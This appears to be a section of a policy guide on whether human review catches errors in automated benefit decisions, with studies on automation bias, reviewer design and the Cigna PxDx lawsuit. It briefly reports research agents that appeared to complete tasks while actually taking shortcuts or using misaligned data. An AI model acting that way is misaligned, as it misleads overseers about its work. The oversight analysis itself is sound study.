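About 94 of those 680 people each month qualify for the benefit. Refusing all 680 without reading the files would do about €280,000 of harm, at €3,000 for each wrongful denial. Approving them all would do slightly more, about €293,000, because 586 of them don't qualify. Reading the files would cost €10,200 and, if reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, leave about €112,000 of harm. The agency would do far better to hire two more caseworkers than to refuse or approve everyone by default.

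## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

The case for having a caseworker read every denial was based on the assumption that caseworkers correct 60% of wrong denials. In experiments, reviewers have mostly caught a smaller share of mistakes. They also overturn correct decisions, so evaluating a review process requires counting the mistakes reviewers introduce as well as those they fix.

### How many mistakes do reviewers find?

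In a study described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 American primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with each error properly. The catch rate was therefore about 25 to 35%. Medical Economics adds that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply, yet 75% thought the drafts were safe.

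The experts in *EduPanel* (2026) did somewhat better. A system of three language-model agents rated teaching videos, and the researchers planted errors in some of the ratings before the experts checked them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

Finding mistakes in finished work is hard even when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

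Some reviewers catch most mistakes. In the randomized trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5% probably leaves out any they missed. They were also specialists working on complex cases in their own field, which is quite different from reading hundreds of similar benefit claims.

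Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers matched the *EduPanel* experts and overruled the agent whenever they disagreed with it. Each month they would correct 194 of the 440 wrongful denials, but would also approve 276 people whom the agent had rightly refused. At the earlier figures of €3,000 for a wrongful denial and €500 for a wrongful approval, the corrections would prevent €582,000 of harm, while the wrongful approvals and the reviews would cost €186,000. Review would still be worth paying for, but caseworkers would confirm the wrongful denials of the other 246 eligible people.

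### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The best-known explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

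| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. A caseworker who would have read a foreign payslip correctly may therefore misread it after seeing the agent's wrong figure.

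Checking more carefully doesn't necessarily solve this, because people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

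The same thing could happen with the applicant whose payslip covered two months. A caseworker checking the agent's figure of 3,000 euros will find it on the payslip and may not think to ask how many months it covers.

Reviewers do better when they have information the system lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and found that participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to them. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. A caseworker who sees only the documents the agent was given has little extra knowledge unless she has learned from experience what the agent gets wrong, though she could get more by phoning the applicant.

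Agents make the missing information harder to notice. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The paper doesn't report how often reviewers caught such problems, but it shows why reading the final output may not be enough. If the benefits agent asked an applicant for the wrong document three weeks ago, the caseworker may see only that the right one is missing.

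Passi and Singh also argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Most experiments don't test this well, since they include far more mistakes than a good system would make. The physicians' drafts were wrong 22% of the time, and the later mammogram suggestions 30%. If only 1% of the benefits agent's denials were wrong, a caseworker would read about 99 correct denials for every mistake.

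When mistakes are rare, checking less can be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a draft financial statement takes 27 minutes and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. Checking everything is then worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. A language model acting as the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors after checking one line, 48% after three and all of them after nine. Too little checking can therefore produce a low catch rate on its own, without tiredness or boredom.

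Human reviewers get tired and often have little time. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). The experiments probably understate this problem, because rating 50 mammograms or editing 18 messages is much less tiring than reading benefit claims for months.

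Agreeing with the system may also be safer for the reviewer. A caseworker who confirms a wrong denial can point out that the software made the same mistake, but if she overturns a correct denial, the mistake is hers alone. If she has to justify changes but not confirmations, agreeing also saves her time.

### When reviewers add mistakes of their own

When a reviewer misses an error, the applicant is no worse off than without the review. But a reviewer may do new harm by overturning a correct decision, and this risk matters more as the system improves.

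*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
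|---|---:|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice usually improved people's performance. But where the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI would have done alone, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one study that used the same design for both:

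- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.
- In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

Researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average.

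The results behind these averages vary widely, and many come from laboratory experiments with systems that are now old. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The finding that relative skill matters is still useful to the benefits agency. Its caseworkers used to refuse 5% of eligible applicants and the agent refuses 6.1%, so review has a reasonable chance of helping. If a later agent refused only 2%, the same caseworkers could easily make its decisions worse.

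Physicians can also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomized trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may not have known how to ask for it.

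People and AI can work together more successfully. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups did better than people or AI systems alone because people and AI made different kinds of errors. But this method pools several diagnoses, so an agency that lets one caseworker overrule the agent can't expect the same benefit.

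### Does a human reviewer prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Part of their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did in an earlier task, such as adding up numbers.

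About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce nationality bias. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

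The participants' own preferences also affected the results. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of candidate they liked, but in their measurements these preferences had about the same influence with or without AI. The fair AI therefore didn't make participants' biases worse, but it didn't stop those biases from affecting their choices either.

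In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This suggests that a reviewer may not correct discrimination if she thinks it serves the organisation.

The experiment has limits. Even when the AI clearly preferred the first applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Following the AI would have earned most of them more, but the sums were only a few euros. Professionals with a real vacancy to fill might pay more attention to the AI or to its faults.

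The results are discouraging for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias also stems from the reviewer's motivation and organisation, which the provider doesn't control. They add that the bias is hard to prove in court, since often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been.

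When most of a system's decisions are right, reviewers can harm many people by wrongly overturning even a small share of them. Suppose the benefits agency also had caseworkers check all 6,800 approvals, and they matched the *EduPanel* experts' catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10%. They would catch about 35 of the 80 wrongful approvals and refuse 672 eligible people. They would probably question fewer approvals once they saw how rarely the agent was wrong. But even if they overturned only 1% of the correct approvals, they would add 67 wrongful denials a month.

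### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Given this evidence, a law that requires human review might protect people less than it seems to. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that such laws can do harm. The argument has four steps:

- Many policies respond to the risks of government algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green surveyed 41 such policies.
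- People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies expect.
- The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms seem safe enough to adopt, without fixing them.
- When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green cites *State v. Loomis* (2016) to show how oversight makes an algorithm acceptable. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard the scores. A Detroit case shows how blame can shift. After police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Passi and Singh see the same danger with agents, whose users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.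 The caseworkers who signed the benefits agency's 246 remaining wrongful denials could be in that position.

Green proposes replacing individual oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

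One reply is that the claim about people's abilities is too broad. The cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations, and an article in The Parliament Magazine mentions research in which child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's bad advice. The article proposes that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023) similarly argues that organisations should use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. Green would also allow oversight that is supported by evidence, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The two sides differ more on whether the public should also have to approve the algorithm.

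It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, because that would require knowing what governments would have done without the rules. Some would have dropped the algorithm, but others might have used it with nobody checking. At the benefits agency, removing the reviewers and changing nothing else would leave another 194 eligible people without money every month. Public approval could prevent the agency from buying a bad agent, but it couldn't correct a misread payslip in an individual file.

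A law can deal with blame more directly by making the organisation liable regardless of what its reviewers did. The Dutch authority fined Uber when it found the company's human involvement inadequate. A fine doesn't stop a manager from disciplining a caseworker, but it gives the company a reason to find out whether review works. The argument that oversight can legitimise a bad system seems strongest where nobody measures what share of errors reviewers catch, because an agency can then cite its reviewers as a safeguard even if they correct nothing.

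### Should a person decide even when the system is more accurate?

So far, the case for a human reviewer has depended on whether the reviewer improves the decisions. In *The ADM moment* (November 2026), privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that this is a weak foundation, because oversight of the kind in the AI Act will become less persuasive as AI becomes more accurate than people. Data protection rules on automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, rest instead on self-determination, so on this view they keep their force however accurate the system is.

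*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) explains that self-determination has at least two meanings here. It can mean that people control the data about them, or that their dignity and the free development of their personality are protected. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity that humans must have genuine oversight of every consequential decision about a person's rights or well-being.

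Vaccaro and colleagues' results support the first half of Min's argument, since people who had the final say over an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. But accuracy is still a reason for human involvement even when a system is better than the average caseworker. An agent could read every file perfectly and still refuse an eligible applicant because a document was missing. A person who talks to the applicant might catch that mistake. Somebody also has to notice if the system stops being accurate, for example after a change in the benefit rules.

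The second half of the argument is harder to assess, because it isn't obvious that self-determination requires a human decision-maker. An applicant has no more control over a caseworker's refusal than over an agent's. If self-determination means control over data, it seems to support a right to see the data, correct it and object to the result. It might even support a right to choose the agent over a caseworker, since someone who expects the caseworker to be prejudiced against her could reasonably prefer the agent.

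Dignity is a better reason to want a human reviewer. Reuben Binns, one of two scholars whose disagreement Green discusses, argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgment about the particular case. This is more convincing when the decision requires more judgment. Checking whether an income is above 1,800 euros requires little, but whether an applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline may depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Even then, the applicant gets individual consideration only if the reviewer really thinks about her case, and a caseworker with automation bias may not.

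The most serious objection to human review is that human decision-makers treat some people worse than others. Green cites evidence that judges overrode the recommendations of risk-assessment tools more harshly for Black defendants. Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision and argues instead for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

Suppose a future version of the benefits agent wrongly refuses 2% of eligible people in each group, while caseworkers refuse 4% in Group A and 9% in Group B:

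| Wrongful denials a month | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent decides | 115 | 28 | 143 |
| Caseworkers decide | 230 | 126 | 356 |

Requiring a person to decide would cause another 213 eligible people to lose their benefits each month, 98 of them in Group B. It would be difficult to justify the rule to those 98 people by saying that it protects their dignity. Min's argument could still justify some extra mistakes, since people often accept a less accurate process to get a fair hearing. But the people harmed by those mistakes should have some say in whether to accept them.

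A right to ask for a caseworker would give them that choice, provided they know how often the agent and the caseworkers are wrong. It would also help if caseworkers could overturn the agent's refusals but not its approvals, so that no eligible person would lose benefits because of a caseworker's prejudice. If a quarter of the 143 people asked for a review and caseworkers corrected 60% of those denials, about 21 more people would get their benefits. There would also be some wrongful approvals, and the agency would still have to find the mistakes in the other 122 cases itself.

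## How can a review process be designed so that the reviewer really decides?

Reviewers often miss mistakes, partly because of conditions the organisation controls, such as how much time they have, what they see first and what happens to them when they disagree with the agent. A law that requires human review has to set those conditions in terms that someone can check.

### What Colorado's definition requires

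The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone the deployer designates and who has the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

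A deployer could satisfy most of this on paper with a job description and a slide show. The benefits agency can make each requirement observable by keeping a record of it:

| Requirement | What the agency can record |
|---|---|
| Authority | Whether a reviewer's change takes effect without a manager's approval, and how often managers reverse one |
| Primary evidence | Which documents she opened before deciding, and which facts she noted from them |
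| Training | Her results on practice files with known mistakes |
| Not defaulting to the output | How many of the agent's mistakes she corrects when the agency knows the right answer |
| Information about the system | Whether she can name the agent's known weaknesses, such as foreign payslips |

A reviewer's formal authority can mean little in practice. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. Those reviewers are allowed to overrule the software, but they know what their employer wants. Colorado's definition doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the people who made the first decision or who pay for the benefits.

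Primary evidence means the payslip itself, not the agent's summary of it. Showing reviewers this evidence conflicts somewhat with IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs and raw data. The agency could show a short summary in which every fact links to its source page, and accept a decision only after the reviewer has opened those pages. Colorado requires only "available" evidence, so the reviewer need not look for more. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would sometimes have the reviewer contact the applicant, for example about a form field the applicant left empty for a good reason.

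The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, instead calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of the decisions (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). A trained caseworker who reads every page but overlooks that a payslip covers two months would meet Colorado's definition without improving the decision. The EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

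In a case study for IMDA by the recruitment company X0PA, recruiters can override the agents' recommendations, and they see matching scores and the reasons for each ranking. They are also trained on the agents' known weaknesses, such as misreading unusual career paths. As described, this process would meet much of what Colorado requires on authority, training and information. But X0PA is describing its own product, and it doesn't report any results, such as how often recruiters disagree with a ranking, how long they spend on a candidate or whether they read the original applications. A customer could find out more by adding a few strong candidates with unusual careers and low scores, and counting how many the recruiters select anyway.

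### How many reviewers does the agency need?

If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the agency's 3,200 monthly denials takes 1,067 hours. The earlier estimate was 140 review hours a month per caseworker. Training and discussion of hard cases could easily reduce that to 120, in which case the agency would need nine reviewers.

At two minutes each, the same reviews take 107 hours, so one person can do them all. Reviews that short are probably reviews in name only, because she would have time to check that the agent had copied a figure correctly but hardly any to compare the payslip with the application form and the bank statements.

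If 20 minutes of review cost €15, the quick review would cost the agency €4,800 a month and the longer one €48,000. At €3,000 of harm for each wrongful denial, the longer review would be worth the extra €43,200 if it found at least 15 more of the 440 mistakes than the quick one.

Suppose the nine reviewers correct 60% of the wrongful denials in each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
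| Wrongful denials before review | 230 | 210 | 440 |
| Wrongful denials after review | 92 | 84 | 176 |
| Wrong-denial rate before review | 4.0% | 15% | 6.1% |
| Wrong-denial rate after review | 1.6% | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Review helps both groups, but eligible people in Group B are still nearly four times as likely to lose their benefit as those in the other group. If reviewers catch the same share of mistakes in each group, both rates fall by the same proportion and the ratio between them stays the same. Group B's rate is now within the 7% cap, but the gap between the groups is 4.4 percentage points, still more than twice the two-point limit.

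The agency can use these limits to calculate what share of wrongful denials reviewers must correct. To keep Group B within the 7% cap, they must correct at least 112 of its 210 wrongful denials, or 53%. To bring the gap within two points, with Group A's rate unchanged, they must correct 160, or 76%. Few of the reviewers in the experiments came close to that. The agency would do better to fix how the agent reads foreign payslips, or stop giving it those cases. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), also from EDPS, is stricter and says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use yet.

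Nine reviewers also leave almost no slack. They can read 3,240 denials a month, and if one is ill for a month, 320 people have to wait. A tenth reviewer would cover most absences. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, which here would be 18 files in a six-hour day. The agency also has to decide what happens to files above that limit, because otherwise a manager with a backlog will be tempted to shorten the reviews. The 20 minutes per file is an assumption, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests measuring, before the system goes live, how long reviewers need.

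### What would help reviewers, and what would it cost?

The European guidance recommends many ways to improve review but rarely measures how well they work. For the benefits agency, the main options compare like this:

| Design choice | Extra hours a month | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| Record key facts before seeing the agent's answer | 107, at two minutes a file | Indirect: wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate |
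| Mix one approval into the queue for every four denials | 267 | A recommendation, without measurements |
| Write a reason for every decision | 107, at two minutes a file | A recommendation, without measurements |
| Rotate reviewers between tasks | Few | A recommendation, without measurements |
| Limit the caseload | None, with nine reviewers | Indirect: a language model found more errors when it checked more |
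| Have a second person review every denial | 1,067 | Indirect: groups diagnosed patients better than individuals |
| Protect reviewers who disagree | None | A study of Polish job centres |

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the algorithm's output seems the most promising approach, because it addresses how automation bias works. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this cognitive forcing, and suggests comparing the reviewer's decisions with the algorithm's output afterwards. At the agency, a reviewer could open the payslip and enter the income and the period it covers before the agent's figure appears, without having to decide the whole case twice. With the two-month payslip, entering the period would probably expose the mistake.

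This might not improve decisions overall, since making people consider both answers gave no general advantage in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. A caseworker who is bad at reading foreign payslips may also enter a wrong figure first and then stick to it.

Hiding the agent's answer doesn't work if every file in the queue is a denial, because the reviewer already knows what the agent decided. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. The agency could mix in 800 approvals a month, which would also serve as its random check on approvals. The agency should not stop a payment just because one reviewer has doubts. A red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" on the screen can also influence a reviewer before she has read anything.

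Reviewers should give written reasons for every decision, so that confirming a denial isn't easier than overturning it. IMDA suggests that people could be required to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. A useful reason cites the evidence, for example "payslip of 30 April covers one month and matches the form". Reviewers may start pasting the same sentence into different cases, but the agency can search for repeated text.

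The EDPS recommends rotating reviewers between tasks so that checking doesn't become a habit. But if the agency rotates them too often, it moves caseworkers away from work they have learned to do, such as reading foreign payslips. It could instead have each reviewer decide new claims without the agent on some days. This would maintain reviewers' skills and show how accurate they are on their own.

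### Is a second reviewer worth it?

For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements. The agency would need 18 reviewers to read every denial twice.

If two reviewers each caught 60% of the mistakes and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), leaving only 70 wrongful denials a month. But some mistakes are hard for anyone to see, for example when the payslips are in a language that nobody in the office reads. If no reviewer would notice 30% of all mistakes, each would have to catch 86% of the rest to reach 60% overall, and two reviewers together would catch only 69% of all mistakes.

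Even then, a second review would be worth its cost by the agency's figures. It would cost at most €48,000 and find about 38 more wrongful denials, which represent €114,000 of harm. But a translator would probably find more for less money. If the agency uses second reviewers, they shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision, since they could defer to a colleague as easily as to the agent.

### Protecting reviewers who disagree

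A case from Poland shows why reviewers need protection. Public job centres there used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into profiles, and staff could correct the result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska which found that staff rarely did so. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

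The agency needs a record of reviewers' changes, but the problem in Poland was that staff expected questions only when they disagreed with the algorithm. The agency could examine as many confirmed denials as overturned ones, and treat a wrongly confirmed denial at least as seriously as a wrongly overturned one. A reviewer's change should also take effect without her manager's signature.

EDPS goes further and recommends that reviewers have the power to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. A reviewer at the agency who sees the agent misread the same kind of payslip for the fifth time in a week can correct five files, but she could protect everyone else who sends one by stopping the agent from deciding such cases. When something goes wrong, EDPS wants the organisation to look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. In the opinion piece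 *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the systems currently penalise the person who can override them.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The agency can test whether reviewers accept the agent's answer by default by giving them files in which the agent is wrong and the right answer is already known. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping, and EDPS recommends it to keep reviewers alert. The test also avoids the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier raise, because the agency knows the right answer.

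The agency could run the test like this:

- Take old cases in which a careful re-examination found a wrongful denial, and change the personal details.
- Present each one with the agent's original answer, so that it looks like any other file.
- Add the same number of correct denials, to measure how often reviewers overturn those.
- Make sure that no planted file can lead to a letter or a payment.

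Suppose each of the nine reviewers gets ten wrongful and ten correct denials a month. The 180 files take 60 hours, or half of one reviewer's time. If the team corrects 54 of the 90 wrongful denials, its catch rate is 60%, and the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. A single reviewer who corrects six out of ten could have a true rate from 31% to 83%, so the agency shouldn't judge individuals on one month's results.

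Half of the planted mistakes should come from each group. With 45 in each, if reviewers caught 50% of the mistakes in Group A and only 20% in Group B, the test would usually detect the difference. Detecting a ten-point difference would take several months. The agency could then require reviewers to correct at least 53% of Group B's planted mistakes, because the 7% cap depends on it.

If the planted mistakes are cruder than the agent's real ones, such as an income of 30,000 euros instead of 3,000, the measured catch rate will be too high, because reviewers find large errors more easily, as the *EduPanel* experts did. Planted cases also make mistakes more common. The effect is small at present, since the test adds 90 mistakes to a queue that already contains 440 real ones. If the agent improved so that only 1% of its denials were wrong, there would be 32 real mistakes a month, and most of the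 mistakes reviewers saw would be planted. That might keep reviewers attentive, but the agency would have to continue the tests for the measured rate to stay valid.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can also discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm. An agency that tests its reviewers should tell them so, show them what they missed, and not punish anyone for a single miss.

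### Why override rates and response times are ambiguous

Planted cases take work to prepare, so organisations often use figures that their software already collects. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low override rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final Dutch guidance also includes override rates among its monitoring metrics. The consultation draft called them only a starting point for further investigation, which seems right, because the same rate can result from very different reviews:

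| Reviewers | Denials that are wrong | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find every mistake | 13.75% | 13.75% | 100% |
| Overturn files at random | 13.75% | 13.75% | 14% |
| Find every mistake of a better agent | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Confirm almost everything | 13.75% | 1% | 7% at most |

The agency therefore has to interpret the override rate together with the error rate from its re-examined sample. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by overturning any decision that looked doubtful.

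Response times have the same weakness. A quick decision may mean that the reviewer didn't read the file, or that the applicant plainly earned ten times the limit, and a slow one may mean that she left the file open while she was at lunch. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. At the agency, someone who overturns 12% of denials when the others overturn 3% could be careless, or she could be the only one who notices the foreign payslips, and her results on planted cases would show which.

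### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Some reviews are too short for the reviewer to have read the case. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) recounts ProPublica's 2023 reporting on Cigna, an American health insurer, and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software. Over two months in 2022, Cigna used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

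Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let its doctors sign off on denials in batches, without considering any claim individually. It also alleges that Cigna knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Cigna replied that the plaintiffs had pleaded no facts showing an "illegal scheme".

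At the end of March 2025, the judge let part of the case go ahead. Courthouse News reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. An organisation that promises human review may therefore have to defend the quality of that review, even where no AI law applies. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three plaintiffs also lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can have trouble even proving that the software handled their claim.

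In August 2026 the case was still at the evidence stage. One plaintiff withdrew that month, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent other patients by 29 October, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

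## How can limits be enforced on an agent that acts in many steps?

A reviewer's signature protects an applicant only if the agent can't send the refusal without it. The agent at the invented agency can change records and send letters itself, so the agency has to control each step the agent takes as well as its final decision.

### One application, step by step

The applicant whose payslip covered two months earns 1,500 euros a month, but the agent recorded 3,000. This table follows a claim like hers through the agent and shows where the four kinds of limit apply:

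| Step | Limits that apply | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather records | Transparency: log the source of every fact | Read this applicant's records and nobody else's |
| Request documents | Discrimination: compare repeat requests between groups | Ask twice for the same document, then pass the claim to a caseworker |
| Interpret the rule | Quality: test the interpretation on past cases | Apply interpretations that staff have approved |
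| Decide | Quality and discrimination: measure wrongful denials in each group | Approve ordinary claims, but only propose refusals |
| Write to the database | Human review: a caseworker signs refusals first | Record an approval, or a signed refusal |
| Send the letter | Transparency and human review: specific reasons and a signature | Send an approval, or a signed refusal |

Software can check every letter for a signature, but it can't check a single claim against the quality floor or the discrimination threshold, because those limits concern rates across many claims. The agency can respond to a high rate of wrong denials only after the denials have happened, by taking away the agent's authority to decide.

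The law governing the benefit determines which step has legal effect. If a refusal takes effect when the agency notifies the applicant, the letter is the legally decisive step and starts the time limit for an appeal. But if the applicant already receives the benefit, the database entry can stop her next payment before any letter arrives, so the agency should require a signature for both the entry and the letter. If caseworkers nearly always sign what the agent proposes, the proposal could also count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

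A wrong interpretation can affect many claims. If the agent wrongly decides that a teenager's wages count as household income, it will probably count them for every family with a working teenager. Staff should settle such questions once, instead of leaving the agent to interpret the law for each claim.

### How errors build up

If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it has an 82% chance of finishing without an error (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, the chance falls to 36%. The agency's agent gets 94.8% of cases right overall. To match that over 20 independent steps, an agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time at each step.

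In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a decline of roughly this shape in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, agents had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link in turn. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time when the chain had two steps but only 27% of the time when it had 16. The tasks were artificial and the models are now old, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the figures.

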